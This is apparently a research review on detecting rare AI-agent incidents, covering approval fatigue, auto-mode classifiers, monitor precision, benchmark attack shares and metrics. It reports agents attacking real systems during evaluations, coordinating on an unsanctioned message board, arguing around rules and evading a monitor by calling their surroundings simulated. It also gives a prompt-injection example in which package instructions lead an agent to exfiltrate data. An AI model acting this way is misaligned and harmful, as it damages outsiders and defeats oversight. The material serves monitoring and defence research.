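Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, also studied human reviewers. The 113 participants, none of them professional developers, supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Yan's figures imply that participants who had to approve each action themselves blocked about 60% of the overreach, while an automated reviewer, which was not Anthropic's classifier, blocked about 54%. People did about as well as the automated reviewer when 39% of the actions were overreach and they had only 18 decisions to make.

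Prevalence probably explains only part of the testers' result. The best evidence is that they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, before they had sat through dozens of harmless prompts. That is far more than the 30% to 40% typical of laboratory searches for rare targets. They may have already expected prompts to be safe, since nearly every prompt in daily work is harmless. But it seems more likely that many were not looking for dangerous commands at all. Unlike a radiologist, whose task is to find the tumour, a tester with a coding assignment has to get past the prompt to continue. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests that practitioners' repeated approvals may come from fatigue and the pressure to deliver.

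Research on feedback supports the same conclusion. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "no target" was considerably larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Developers get no such confirmation after approving a command, so the pure effect of prevalence should be smaller at an approval prompt than in many laboratories. However, few of the experiments tested a prevalence below 1%, and dangerous commands may well be rarer than that.

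The email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of messages, falls between the laboratory and the tester study. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) notes that the participants knew they were in a study of phishing but did not know how many attacks to expect. Rarity therefore made attacks more likely to succeed even against people who were watching for them. It presumably has the same effect on people who are not watching, but the tester study can't show how large that effect is because it had no group that saw many dangerous prompts.

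Seeing an agent fail can make people more attentive for a short time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing an agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. With so few cases, the size of that drop is very uncertain.

Planted examples may help for longer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had people label images of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. They mixed in practice images for which the labellers learned the right answer. When half of the practice images were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images. A company could similarly show developers an occasional fake dangerous prompt and tell them whether they had caught it.

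Simply adding reviewers may not work. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous images when only 10% of all images were cancerous, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. Voting amplifies whatever most people do, so if three independent reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, a majority of them would catch about 5%. Blocking a command when any one of the three objected would catch 35%, but it would also block every safe command that any of them wrongly objected to.

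### Harm in sessions that a safety system had already flagged

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

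These are shares of flagged sessions, and they can't be read as the risk of an ordinary session. For each mode,

harm rate = share of sessions flagged × harm rate among flagged sessions + harm in unflagged sessions as a share of all sessions

Suppose the pipeline misses no harm and flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Then about 6.3 in 10,000 manual sessions contain serious harm, compared with 7.2 in auto mode, which reverses the order among flagged sessions. The order reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic doesn't publish the two flag rates, and they could easily differ, since an agent in auto mode works longer without interruption and has more opportunities to do something suspicious.

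The comparison would be more convincing if the pipeline flagged suspicious attempts whether or not they went through. The two percentages would then measure how often a suspicious attempt ended in harm, which is close to what a permission system is supposed to prevent. Even so, users chose their own mode, and an agent can do more damage when someone keeps manual approval because they work on production systems than when someone lets it run on a side project.

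### Anthropic's interest in the result

The tester study and the comparison of flagged sessions both appeared in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. The same article promotes longer unattended sessions and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, chose the tasks, the dangerous commands and the figures to publish. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which reduces the risk of biased scoring but does not affect those choices.

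Anthropic has also published unfavourable figures, including the 17% miss rate, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The results of the two academic tests, which used harder and more ambiguous tasks, were much less favourable. Willison (2026), an independent developer who writes about agent security, accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it allowed and asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. In Willison's example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool secretly sends out the user's data, but the command would look like an ordinary step in setting up a project.

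## Finding and counting rare incidents in real agent logs

Most of the precision figures so far depend on an assumed attack rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. Measuring the actual rate means finding the malicious sessions in real logs, where they are rare and unlabeled. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to do this in July 2026, after agents in one of its tests acted against outsiders.

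### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test of how well seven models could break into simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

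Ten runs out of 122 is a prevalence of 8.2%, with a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The choice of models matters more still:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
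| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had run each of the seven models equally often, the same rates would have given a prevalence of about 3.4%. The conditions were also unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets.

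According to a developer of agent monitors who studied the accompanying technical report, AISI's staff read all 122 runs by hand, 212,840 messages in total, and ran a scan set to miss as little as possible over about 40,000 further runs. If that scan had turned up nothing new, the prevalence over all the runs would be about 0.025%. The 8.2% is much higher partly because it describes the test in which an alarm had already gone off.

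### Assigned work that looks like an attack

In a cyber evaluation, an agent's task is to find weaknesses, collect passwords and take over machines. The unsanctioned actions used similar techniques and were wrong because of what they targeted. AISI's technical report gives this as a reason live monitoring of such tests is difficult.

Anthropic ran its cyber misuse classifiers on the records of three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many from before the model had reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cyber evaluations because they flag so much.

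A monitor told to allow assigned hacking can also miss real incidents. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% of those in an incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the classifier is told not to block.

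The developer who described AISI's search has a business in this field, and tested a monitor of their own on matched pairs, each made up of a harmful session and a similar benign one. It blocked 50.0% of the harmful sessions and 48.8% of the benign ones. At AISI's prevalence, its precision would be

(0.082 × 0.500) / (0.082 × 0.500 + 0.918 × 0.488) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4%, when picking runs at random would give 8.2%. Among 122 runs like AISI's, the monitor would flag about 60, and five of those would be real.

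The cause was a set of rules that react to single actions, such as using administrator rights. One of these rules fired on 33 harmful sessions and 33 benign ones. Without the rules, the monitor flagged 9.1% of harmful sessions and 4.7% of benign ones. The developer doesn't regard this as an improvement, though the likelihood ratio rose from 1.02 to 1.9. Precision at AISI's prevalence would be about 15%, but the monitor would find only one of the ten runs.

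In another test, the developer gave the monitor a list of the tools the agent was allowed to use. False alarms fell from 42% to zero, but misses rose from 26% to 100%. In all 54 harmful sessions, the agent had done the damage with permitted tools.

These results come from one system, and their author stands to gain if companies decide they need better monitors, although most of the figures are unflattering to his or her own product. Matched pairs also leave out the easy benign sessions, so the monitor would probably raise fewer false alarms at a company whose agents mostly write reports. In a cyber evaluation, nearly all the benign traffic is difficult to classify.

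### Attacks among the sessions nobody reads

AISI could read all its runs because there were only 122. With larger logs, people usually read only what a detector has flagged. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, used a language model to search the logs of its agent evaluations for cheating, and gave it a rubric with examples of what to include and exclude. Human reviewers then validated each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This review removes false alarms from the published cases, but it can't find cases that the model missed. Uber's analysts likewise labelled only the sessions that ADR had flagged.

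Suppose a detector flags 500 of 100,000 sessions, and analysts read all 500 and find 100 real attacks. Precision is 20%. Recall is 83% if the 99,500 unflagged sessions contain another 20 attacks, but only 10% if they contain another 900, and the analysts can't tell which from the alerts alone. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when only patients who test positive have their diagnosis confirmed.

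A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out the logs that contain them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have accessed the internet found three incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that investigates such incidents. It was in one of the transcripts with internet access that the review had left out.

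Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. The initial scan probably missed little, because an agent can't break into an outside system without some contact with the internet. Claude's recall in the review is less certain. A reviewer who finds only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

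### How many unflagged sessions to read

To estimate recall, analysts must also read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. The sample must be large because missed attacks are even rarer than attacks overall. In the example with 20 missed attacks among 99,500 unflagged sessions, a random sample of 1,000 would have an 82% chance of containing none of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the analysts would have to read nearly 14,000 sessions.

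A sample without attacks still sets an upper limit on how many the detector missed. The table uses the same formula as for ADR's zero false alarms and assumes analysts found 100 attacks among the flagged sessions.

| Unflagged sessions read, all benign | Missed attacks there could still be | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | 25% |
| 3,000 | about 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | about 30 | 77% |

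This is feasible for short sessions. AISI's runs averaged about 1,700 messages each, so 14,000 of them would come to roughly 24 million messages.

Analysts can reduce the work by reading a larger share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to account for the uneven sampling. If they read half of the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and find five attacks, that suggests ten in the group. If they also read 2,000 of the remaining 97,500 and find none, there could still be up to about 146 attacks among those. The method therefore works best when missed attacks tend to have high scores, and sometimes they don't. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated and the monitor relied on that description. When Anthropic removed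 the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A team could run a detector with and without the reasoning and read the sessions on which the results differ.

The readers can miss attacks too. People overlook the most when what they are looking for is rare, and here they read 14,000 sessions to find about three attacks. A team can measure how many attacks readers miss by mixing known attacks into the sample and counting how many they catch.

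### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

With known error rates, a team can estimate prevalence without reading any sessions. For a detector with recall R and false-positive rate F,

flag rate = πR + (1 − π)F

Solving for the prevalence π gives

π = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct surveys made with imperfect tests. Take the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, a recall of 83% and an FPR of 0.4%, and suppose that the classifier blocks 0.5% of a company's tool calls. Then

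π = (0.005 − 0.004) / (0.83 − 0.004) ≈ 0.0012

About 0.12% of calls are dangerous, and four out of five blocks are false alarms. The trouble is that the estimate depends on a small difference between two small numbers:

| True FPR | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.30% | 0.24% |
| 0.40% | 0.12% |
| 0.45% | 0.06% |
| 0.50% | 0% |
| 0.54% | below zero |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR is enough to double the prevalence estimate or reduce it to zero. Anthropic measured its 0.4% FPR on 10,000 calls, so the 95% interval is about 0.29% to 0.54%, and the prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.25%. Recall matters much less. Anthropic's results on 52 dangerous actions are consistent with a recall of 70% to 91%, which gives a prevalence between 0.11% and 0.14%. To estimate prevalence to within 0.03 percentage points, the company would need to measure the FPR on about 245,000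 calls that it knew were harmless.

It would also have to know this from a source other than the classifier. If a team measures the FPR on live traffic by counting every block as a false alarm, the measured FPR equals the flag rate, and the formula gives a prevalence of zero however many attacks the traffic contains.

Reading the flagged cases gives a much better estimate, because precision then comes from the company's own data:

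π = flag rate × precision / R

If 100 of 500 blocked calls are dangerous, the 95% interval for precision is 17% to 24%. Estimated prevalence is again about 0.12%, but the range is now roughly 0.09% to 0.17%, even if the errors in precision and recall push the estimate in the same direction. It is still uncertain whether recall measured on known attacks also applies to attacks that nobody has noticed.

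Published rates are often uncorrected flag rates. Anthropic used a language model to look for training episodes in which Mythos 5 recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. The model flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late. If its recall were 80% and its FPR 1%, which are plausible values, the true rates would be 3.0%, 0.9% and 1.3%. With an FPR of 1.7%, the midway rate would be zero. The fall from early to midway is more reliable than any of the three levels, because a constant FPR cancels out when one rate is subtracted from another.

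### Published rates and their units

The incident reports of 2026 give several rates, all from evaluation or training logs:

| What counts as a case | Cases with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in AISI's cyber test | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have got online | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
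| Mythos 5 training episodes with a reckless or dishonest act excused as simulated | Estimated from a sample | 1 in 4,000 |

The second and third rows describe almost the same incidents, but their rates differ by a factor of about 3,000 because their denominators differ. Most of the 481 million transcripts come from training runs, subagents and other work that had little chance of producing a break-in. The rate in the last row also depends on the denominator. Anthropic graded a sample of episodes from certain families of computer-use tasks and weighted the results by family size. Within those families, the rate was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late, compared with about 0.025% of all episodes.

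Incidents also come in clusters. Of the six runs in Anthropic's first review, four attacked the same company, whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. An attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, is a more extreme case. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. These could be counted as 700 malicious sessions or as one incident. Because the agents were coordinating, a detector that caught all 700 would have done something closer to passing one test than passing 700.

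None of these rates comes from customers' traffic or measures prompt injections. Uber's security team called injections surprisingly rare but published no rate. The closest figures from ordinary work are the rough upper limits calculated earlier. Uber's filter caught credentials in at most about 0.1% of sessions, and at most about 0.5% of Anthropic employees' tool calls were dangerous actions. Both limits depend on assumptions about how the companies counted, so an attack rate of 1% or 0.1% in a benchmark is still a guess.

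### Rates from simulated incidents

Researchers can produce more incidents by simulating the conditions in which one occurred. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cyber challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic ran a similar simulation and counted the runs with any severely harmful action.

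| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The two rates for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since creating a fake identity was enough to count in Anthropic's simulation. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to bring out bad behaviour, and warns that this probably raised the rates.

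Models may behave differently when they notice that they are in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89% of them it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop after Mythos 5 reflects better behaviour.

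Even an accurate simulation measures only the rate of harm under the conditions it simulates. The rate in real use is that figure multiplied by the share of sessions in which those conditions arise. If one session in 10,000 combined an impossible task with open internet access and vague limits, Mythos 5's 60% rate would add six incidents per 100,000 sessions. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its simulation occur in deployment.

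## How benchmark designers choose the share of attacks and report results

Nobody has published a reliable attack rate for ordinary agent traffic, so anyone who builds a test set has to pick a share of attacks without knowing the real one. Designers take four approaches:

| Design | Examples | Attack share | Source of the precision figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low share | ADR-Bench, StepShield | 13.9%, 8.1% | The test set as it stands | Few attacks, so recall is uncertain |
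| Separate pools | Anthropic's tests of auto mode | None | Error rates and an assumed prevalence | No test of how a system reacts to rarity |
| Natural traffic | AISI's review of its own runs | Whatever occurs | The traffic itself | Someone has to find the attacks |
| Balanced or attack-heavy | PIDS-Bench, BIPIA | 53%, 67% | The test set, unless someone reweights it | Raw precision and F1 are far too high |

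These designs overlap. A balanced set works as two separate pools once its makers publish the error counts for each class, and Abbasi and colleagues used AgentDrift this way. In practice, a designer decides how many cases of each class to collect and which score to report as the main result.

### Natural traffic and claims of realism

Real traffic contains the kinds of text that a detector has to handle. *ToxicChat* (2023), a benchmark for detecting toxic messages, consists of real chats between users and an AI model, and it separately labels jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Older toxicity detectors failed on these chats. On real conversations, a model trained on *ToxicChat* outperformed models trained on data sets ten times as large.

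The share of bad cases in natural traffic depends on where the traffic comes from. *ShareChat* (2025), which presents a collection of chatbot conversations from several platforms, compares toxicity rates across collections using the same moderation tool. The tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, 3.08% in the older LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 6.05% in WildChat. These raw rates include the tool's errors. If they were attack rates, a detector with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2% would have a precision of 57% on ShareChat and 74% on WildChat.

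Lakera, which sells a prompt-injection filter, says that the ratio of benign to malicious inputs in its PINT benchmark "closely mirrors our real-world observations". The benchmark has 3,007 English inputs, including injections, jailbreaks, hard negatives, user chats and public documents. A set of that size would contain about 30 attacks at a share of 1% and three at 0.1%, too few to measure recall well. Even if the ratio is accurate for the traffic Lakera sees as a security vendor, another company's agents may encounter attacks far less often.

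### Three attack shares from AgentDojo

AgentDojo has no attack share of its own, and three teams have drawn very different ones from it:

| Team | One case is | Malicious | Benign | Attack share | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A task | 38 | 55 | 41% | 0.58 |
| Liu | A tool output | 432 | 585 | 42% | 0.60 |
| Abbasi and colleagues | A recorded run | 2,294 | 392 | 85% | 0.92 |

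The first two shares are nearly equal by coincidence. Each attack template that Liu inserted changes 144 of the 339 tool outputs and leaves 195 unchanged, so the share stays at 42% no matter how many templates the set combines.

The 85% share arises mainly because AgentDojo pairs each task with several attacks, so each model's records contain many more attacked runs than clean ones. Abbasi and colleagues also dropped very short runs, which removed more benign runs than compromised ones. Without that rule, the share would have been 79%.

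How designers treat failed attacks matters even more. The agent resisted the injection in 4,987 runs. Counting these runs as benign would lower the malicious share to 30%, and counting them as malicious would raise it to 95%. The choice also affects AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. When failed attacks are included among the negatives, the AUROC of the combined model trained on AgentDrift rises from 0.47 to 0.63, because the model gives them lower scores than it gives ordinary benign runs. The added runs are a different kind of negative, so reweighting can't correct for their effect.

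### Whether the test set should be imbalanced

Saito and Rehmsmeier write that final test data should ideally have the same class shares as the population, but that those shares are usually unknown. The argument against this is that reweighting gives precision at any prevalence, so discarding attacks to reach a realistic share only widens the uncertainty intervals, as it did in Abbasi and colleagues' earlier version.

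A balanced set isn't necessarily best. Suppose a team can label 2,000 sessions, and its detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%. The table shows the 95% intervals it would get from three ways of dividing the sessions between attacks and benign sessions.

| Attack share | Attacks | Benign sessions | Interval for recall | Interval for precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 23% to 41% |
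| 5% | 100 | 1,900 | 83% to 94% | 25% to 39% |
| 1% | 20 | 1,980 | 70% to 97% | 24% to 39% |

The balanced set gives the least certain precision. Its FPR comes from only 20 false alarms, while the other two sets have about 40. The interval for precision is narrowest when

attacks / benign cases = √( F(1 − R) / (R(1 − F)) )

which is 0.048 here, or an attack share of about 4.5%. So there is a good statistical reason to make a test set mostly benign, and it has nothing to do with imitating real traffic. It also stops well short of 1%, where recall becomes too uncertain to be of much use. The formula assumes that an attack costs as much to collect as a benign session. If a team already has a thousand attacks, it should use them all and spend its money on benign sessions.

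A low target share of attacks also has the practical benefit of leading designers to collect more benign cases. A designer with 42 attacks needs 378 benign tasks to reach a 10% share, but may collect only 42 if the goal is a balanced set.

The best argument for an imbalanced test is that some systems behave differently when prevalence changes. Reweighting assumes that recall and FPR stay the same, but human reviewers miss more attacks when attacks are rare. The assumption also fails for adaptive thresholds. For example, a monitor that always sends the highest-scoring 1% of sessions to an analyst can't exceed 2% recall on a balanced test set, because half of the sessions are attacks. If 1% of sessions are attacks, the same monitor could catch all of them. Converting the first result into the second requires the underlying scores.

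A team can run both tests. Large separate pools are better for measuring a detector with a fixed threshold. The team can then test the whole system, including the analysts, by planting a few attacks in long streams of benign sessions. It can reuse the same benign sessions many times with different attacks to test an automated monitor, but a person would start to recognise the sessions.

### How many cases a test needs

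The number of benign cases a test needs depends on the upper limit the team wants to establish for the FPR. The table gives the number of independent benign cases needed to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below each limit.

| FPR to stay below | No false alarms | One false alarm | Two false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |
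| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

The first column is roughly three divided by the limit. It is a minimum, and a good detector can easily fail a test of that size. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit in the second row, has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,000 benign cases. A team that expects its detector to be about that good should collect several times as many cases, or it probably won't be able to show that the FPR is below the limit.

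The number of attacks a benchmark needs depends on how precisely the team wants to measure recall. Estimating a recall of 80% to within five percentage points requires about 250 attacks. If attacks make up 1% of the test set, the team would need 25,000 tasks to include that many, and even the 42 attacks in ADR-Bench would require 4,200 tasks. If the team instead uses separate pools, 250 attacks and 3,000 benign cases are enough, so it has to build or label 3,250 cases instead of 25,000.

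### Precision keeps its order, but F1 doesn't

People often use a benchmark to choose between detectors, and a score is safer for this if it ranks them the same way at every prevalence. Precision does so when thresholds are fixed. The detector with the higher likelihood ratio always has the higher precision, because both likelihood ratios are multiplied by the same prior odds. Kim and colleagues calculated the precision of their citation checkers at base rates from 1% to 5%, and the order stayed essentially the same.

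F1 behaves differently. In terms of the error rates and the prevalence π,

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F × (1 − π)/π)

The last term in the denominator is small on a balanced set but can become very large when attacks are rare. Detector A has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5%, while Detector B has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.5%.

| Prevalence | Precision of A | Precision of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
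| 50% | 94.7% | 99.2% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 13.9% (ADR-Bench) | 74.4% | 95.1% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 8.1% (StepShield) | 61.3% | 91.4% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 15.4% | 54.8% | 0.26 | 0.57 |

B has higher precision in every row, but A has higher F1 until prevalence falls to 7.8%. A would therefore have the higher F1 on both benchmarks with low attack shares. If a company chose A for that reason and 1% of its sessions were attacks, A's F1 there would be less than half of B's.

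This happens with real detectors too. In the main test by Kim and colleagues, where 54% of the citations were fabricated, Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 of 0.89 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.63. At a base rate of 2%, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, the models' error rates imply F1 scores of 0.19 for Claude and 0.24 for Gemini. Claude catches 91% of fabrications and Gemini 48%, but Claude also flags three times as many genuine citations.

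One remedy is to calculate F1 for a stated prevalence. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to control language models through their internal features, describes this calibrated F1 and shows that the class shares of the test set do not affect it. This makes scores from different test sets comparable, but someone still has to choose the prevalence, and that choice determines whether A or B scores higher.

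### The dispute over AUPRC

Measures that cover all thresholds don't require choosing one operating point, but researchers disagree about which to use when positives are rare. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved that a detector's ROC curve, which plots recall against FPR, and its precision-recall curve contain the same information for a given test set. If one detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too, and vice versa.

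When the curves cross, the areas under them can favour opposite detectors. Davis and Goadrich constructed an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Curve I belongs to a detector that ranks more than half of the positives near the top but does badly on the rest. Curve II belongs to one that is better on average but gives too many negatives high scores. An analyst who can read only the top of the list should clearly choose the first detector, even though the second has the higher AUROC.

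Saito and Rehmsmeier argued that ROC plots can mislead readers when data are imbalanced, whereas precision-recall plots let them predict how a classifier will perform on future data. A precision of 0.33, for example, means that one flag in three is correct. But the prediction holds only if the test set has the same prevalence as the future data.

Others turned such arguments into a general rule that AUPRC is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the rule is wrong. They rewrite both measures as averages over thresholds placed at the score of each positive case:

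AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / flag rate)

The flag rate is the share of all cases that score above the threshold. It is small near the top of the ranking, so AUPRC penalises false positives there much more heavily than those further down, while AUROC weights all false positives equally.

For example, suppose a detector ranks 1,000 benign sessions and two attacks, with one benign session scoring higher than the first attack and 99 scoring higher than the second. Its AUROC is 0.95, and its AUPRC, calculated as average precision, is 0.26. Moving either attack up one place raises the AUROC by 0.0005. The same move raises the AUPRC by 0.25 for the first attack but only 0.0001 for the second.

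McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug candidates. They prefer AUROC when misses matter more, or when nobody knows yet how people will use the model. Of the 424 publications they found repeating the general rule, 167 cited nothing for it and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common wrong citation was the paper by Davis and Goadrich, which recommends the precision-recall curve but not the area under it.

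Their other objection concerns groups with different prevalences. In a simulation of two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, choosing changes that raised AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. In the more realistic version, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real data sets, the effect was mild and appeared mainly where the groups' rates differed more. Similarly, if a company's finance agents attract most of the attacks, a developer who tunes a detector for AUPRC may improve it for those agents and neglect the rest.

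AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking. This suits detectors that score finished sessions, whether attacks are rare or common, because analysts review the highest-scored sessions first. For a filter that passes its flags to a lightweight second check, avoiding missed attacks matters more than ranking the highest scores correctly, because the second check never receives the attacks that the filter misses. Once a team knows what FPR it can accept, recall at that FPR is more useful than AUPRC or AUROC, which also count thresholds that nobody would use.

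The weighted average precision of Siblini and colleagues calibrates AUPRC so that it can be compared between test sets with different attack shares, but it still gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Siblini and colleagues also compared how several measures rank 30 models on each of 614 data sets. On the roughly balanced sets, which were the majority, even the least correlated measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four sets with under 1% positives, different measures often ranked different models first. Calibrating to a prevalence of 50% on those four sets gave rankings closer to AUROC's than to those of the ordinary precision-based measures.

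The reference prevalence should therefore be realistic. Siblini and colleagues suggest using the lowest expected prevalence when planning a deployment, the historical average when monitoring a running system, and a figure agreed in advance when a vendor guarantees performance to a client. The last suggestion would suit contracts for agent monitoring, since otherwise a month with few attacks would make the vendor's precision look worse.

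Detectors with few distinct scores, such as language models that answer only yes or no, produce precision-recall curves whose points can be far apart. Davis and Goadrich warn against joining such points with a straight line. In one of their examples, this gives an area under the curve of 0.50, when the correct area is 0.031. The step-by-step sum that Abbasi and colleagues use avoids this error.

### Error costs and the best threshold

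Neither precision nor F1 can tell an operator whether A or B is the better choice, because that depends on what the errors cost. If a missed attack costs M and a false alarm costs C, the expected cost per session is

π(1 − R) × M + (1 − π)F × C

Loosening a threshold raises both R and F. It pays as long as

gain in R / rise in F > (1 − π)/π × C/M

Suppose A and B are two thresholds of the same detector. Going from B to A adds 30 percentage points of recall and 4.5 points of FPR, a ratio of 6.7. The table shows which option results in the least total harm for different values of M/C, the harm from a missed attack divided by the harm from a false alarm.

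| Prevalence | Flag nothing | Use B | Use A | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 86 | above 86 |
| 1% | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 15 | 15 to 940 | above 940 |
| 0.1% | below 8 | 8 to 150 | 150 to 9,500 | above 9,500 |

If a false alarm costs $20 of an analyst's time and a missed hijack costs $2,000, the multiple is 100. The operator should then use A if 1% of sessions are attacks, use B if 0.1% are, and have someone read every session if 10% are. When attacks are rare, overestimating prevalence tenfold leads to almost the same mistake as overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe cost curves, which use this fact to combine prevalence and both costs into a single number on the horizontal axis. A reader can then see which detector is cheapest across a range of assumptions.

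Abbasi and colleagues point out that recall in their setting, where the detector runs after the session has ended, measures hijacks found, not harm prevented. For such a detector, the cost of a miss, M, should include only the damage that an alert would still have averted, such as further use of a stolen password. If the money has already gone and nobody can recover it, M may be much smaller than the loss.

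Staff time can also limit the choice of detector. At a prevalence of 0.1%, detector A produces about 51 alerts per 1,000 sessions and detector B about six. A team that can read only 20 has to choose B or leave most of A's alerts unread, however harmful a missed attack would be. Kim and colleagues likewise give the cost ratio and the reviewers' capacity as reasons a conference might rank citation checkers by recall instead of precision.

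### A model report for one detector

A useful report includes enough information for readers to repeat these calculations with their own numbers. For detectors built on language models, it must also include the rule for counting undecided cases. One tool tested by Kim and colleagues has a recall of 82.0% and an FPR of 5.1% if undecided citations count as genuine. Excluding them raises recall to 99.2% and FPR to 5.6%, but the figures then cover only 86% of the citations.

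The report should also give the exact prompt and the test date. When Kim and colleagues reran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same citations, its false positive rate (FPR) had risen from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September. Rewording the prompt changed a model's FPR by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the models' ranking hardly changed.

The combined model from Abbasi and colleagues is a convenient example because readers can recover the raw counts from its published rates. The 95% Wilson intervals below are calculated as if sessions were independent.

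| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Logistic regression on tool counts and ten behavioural features |
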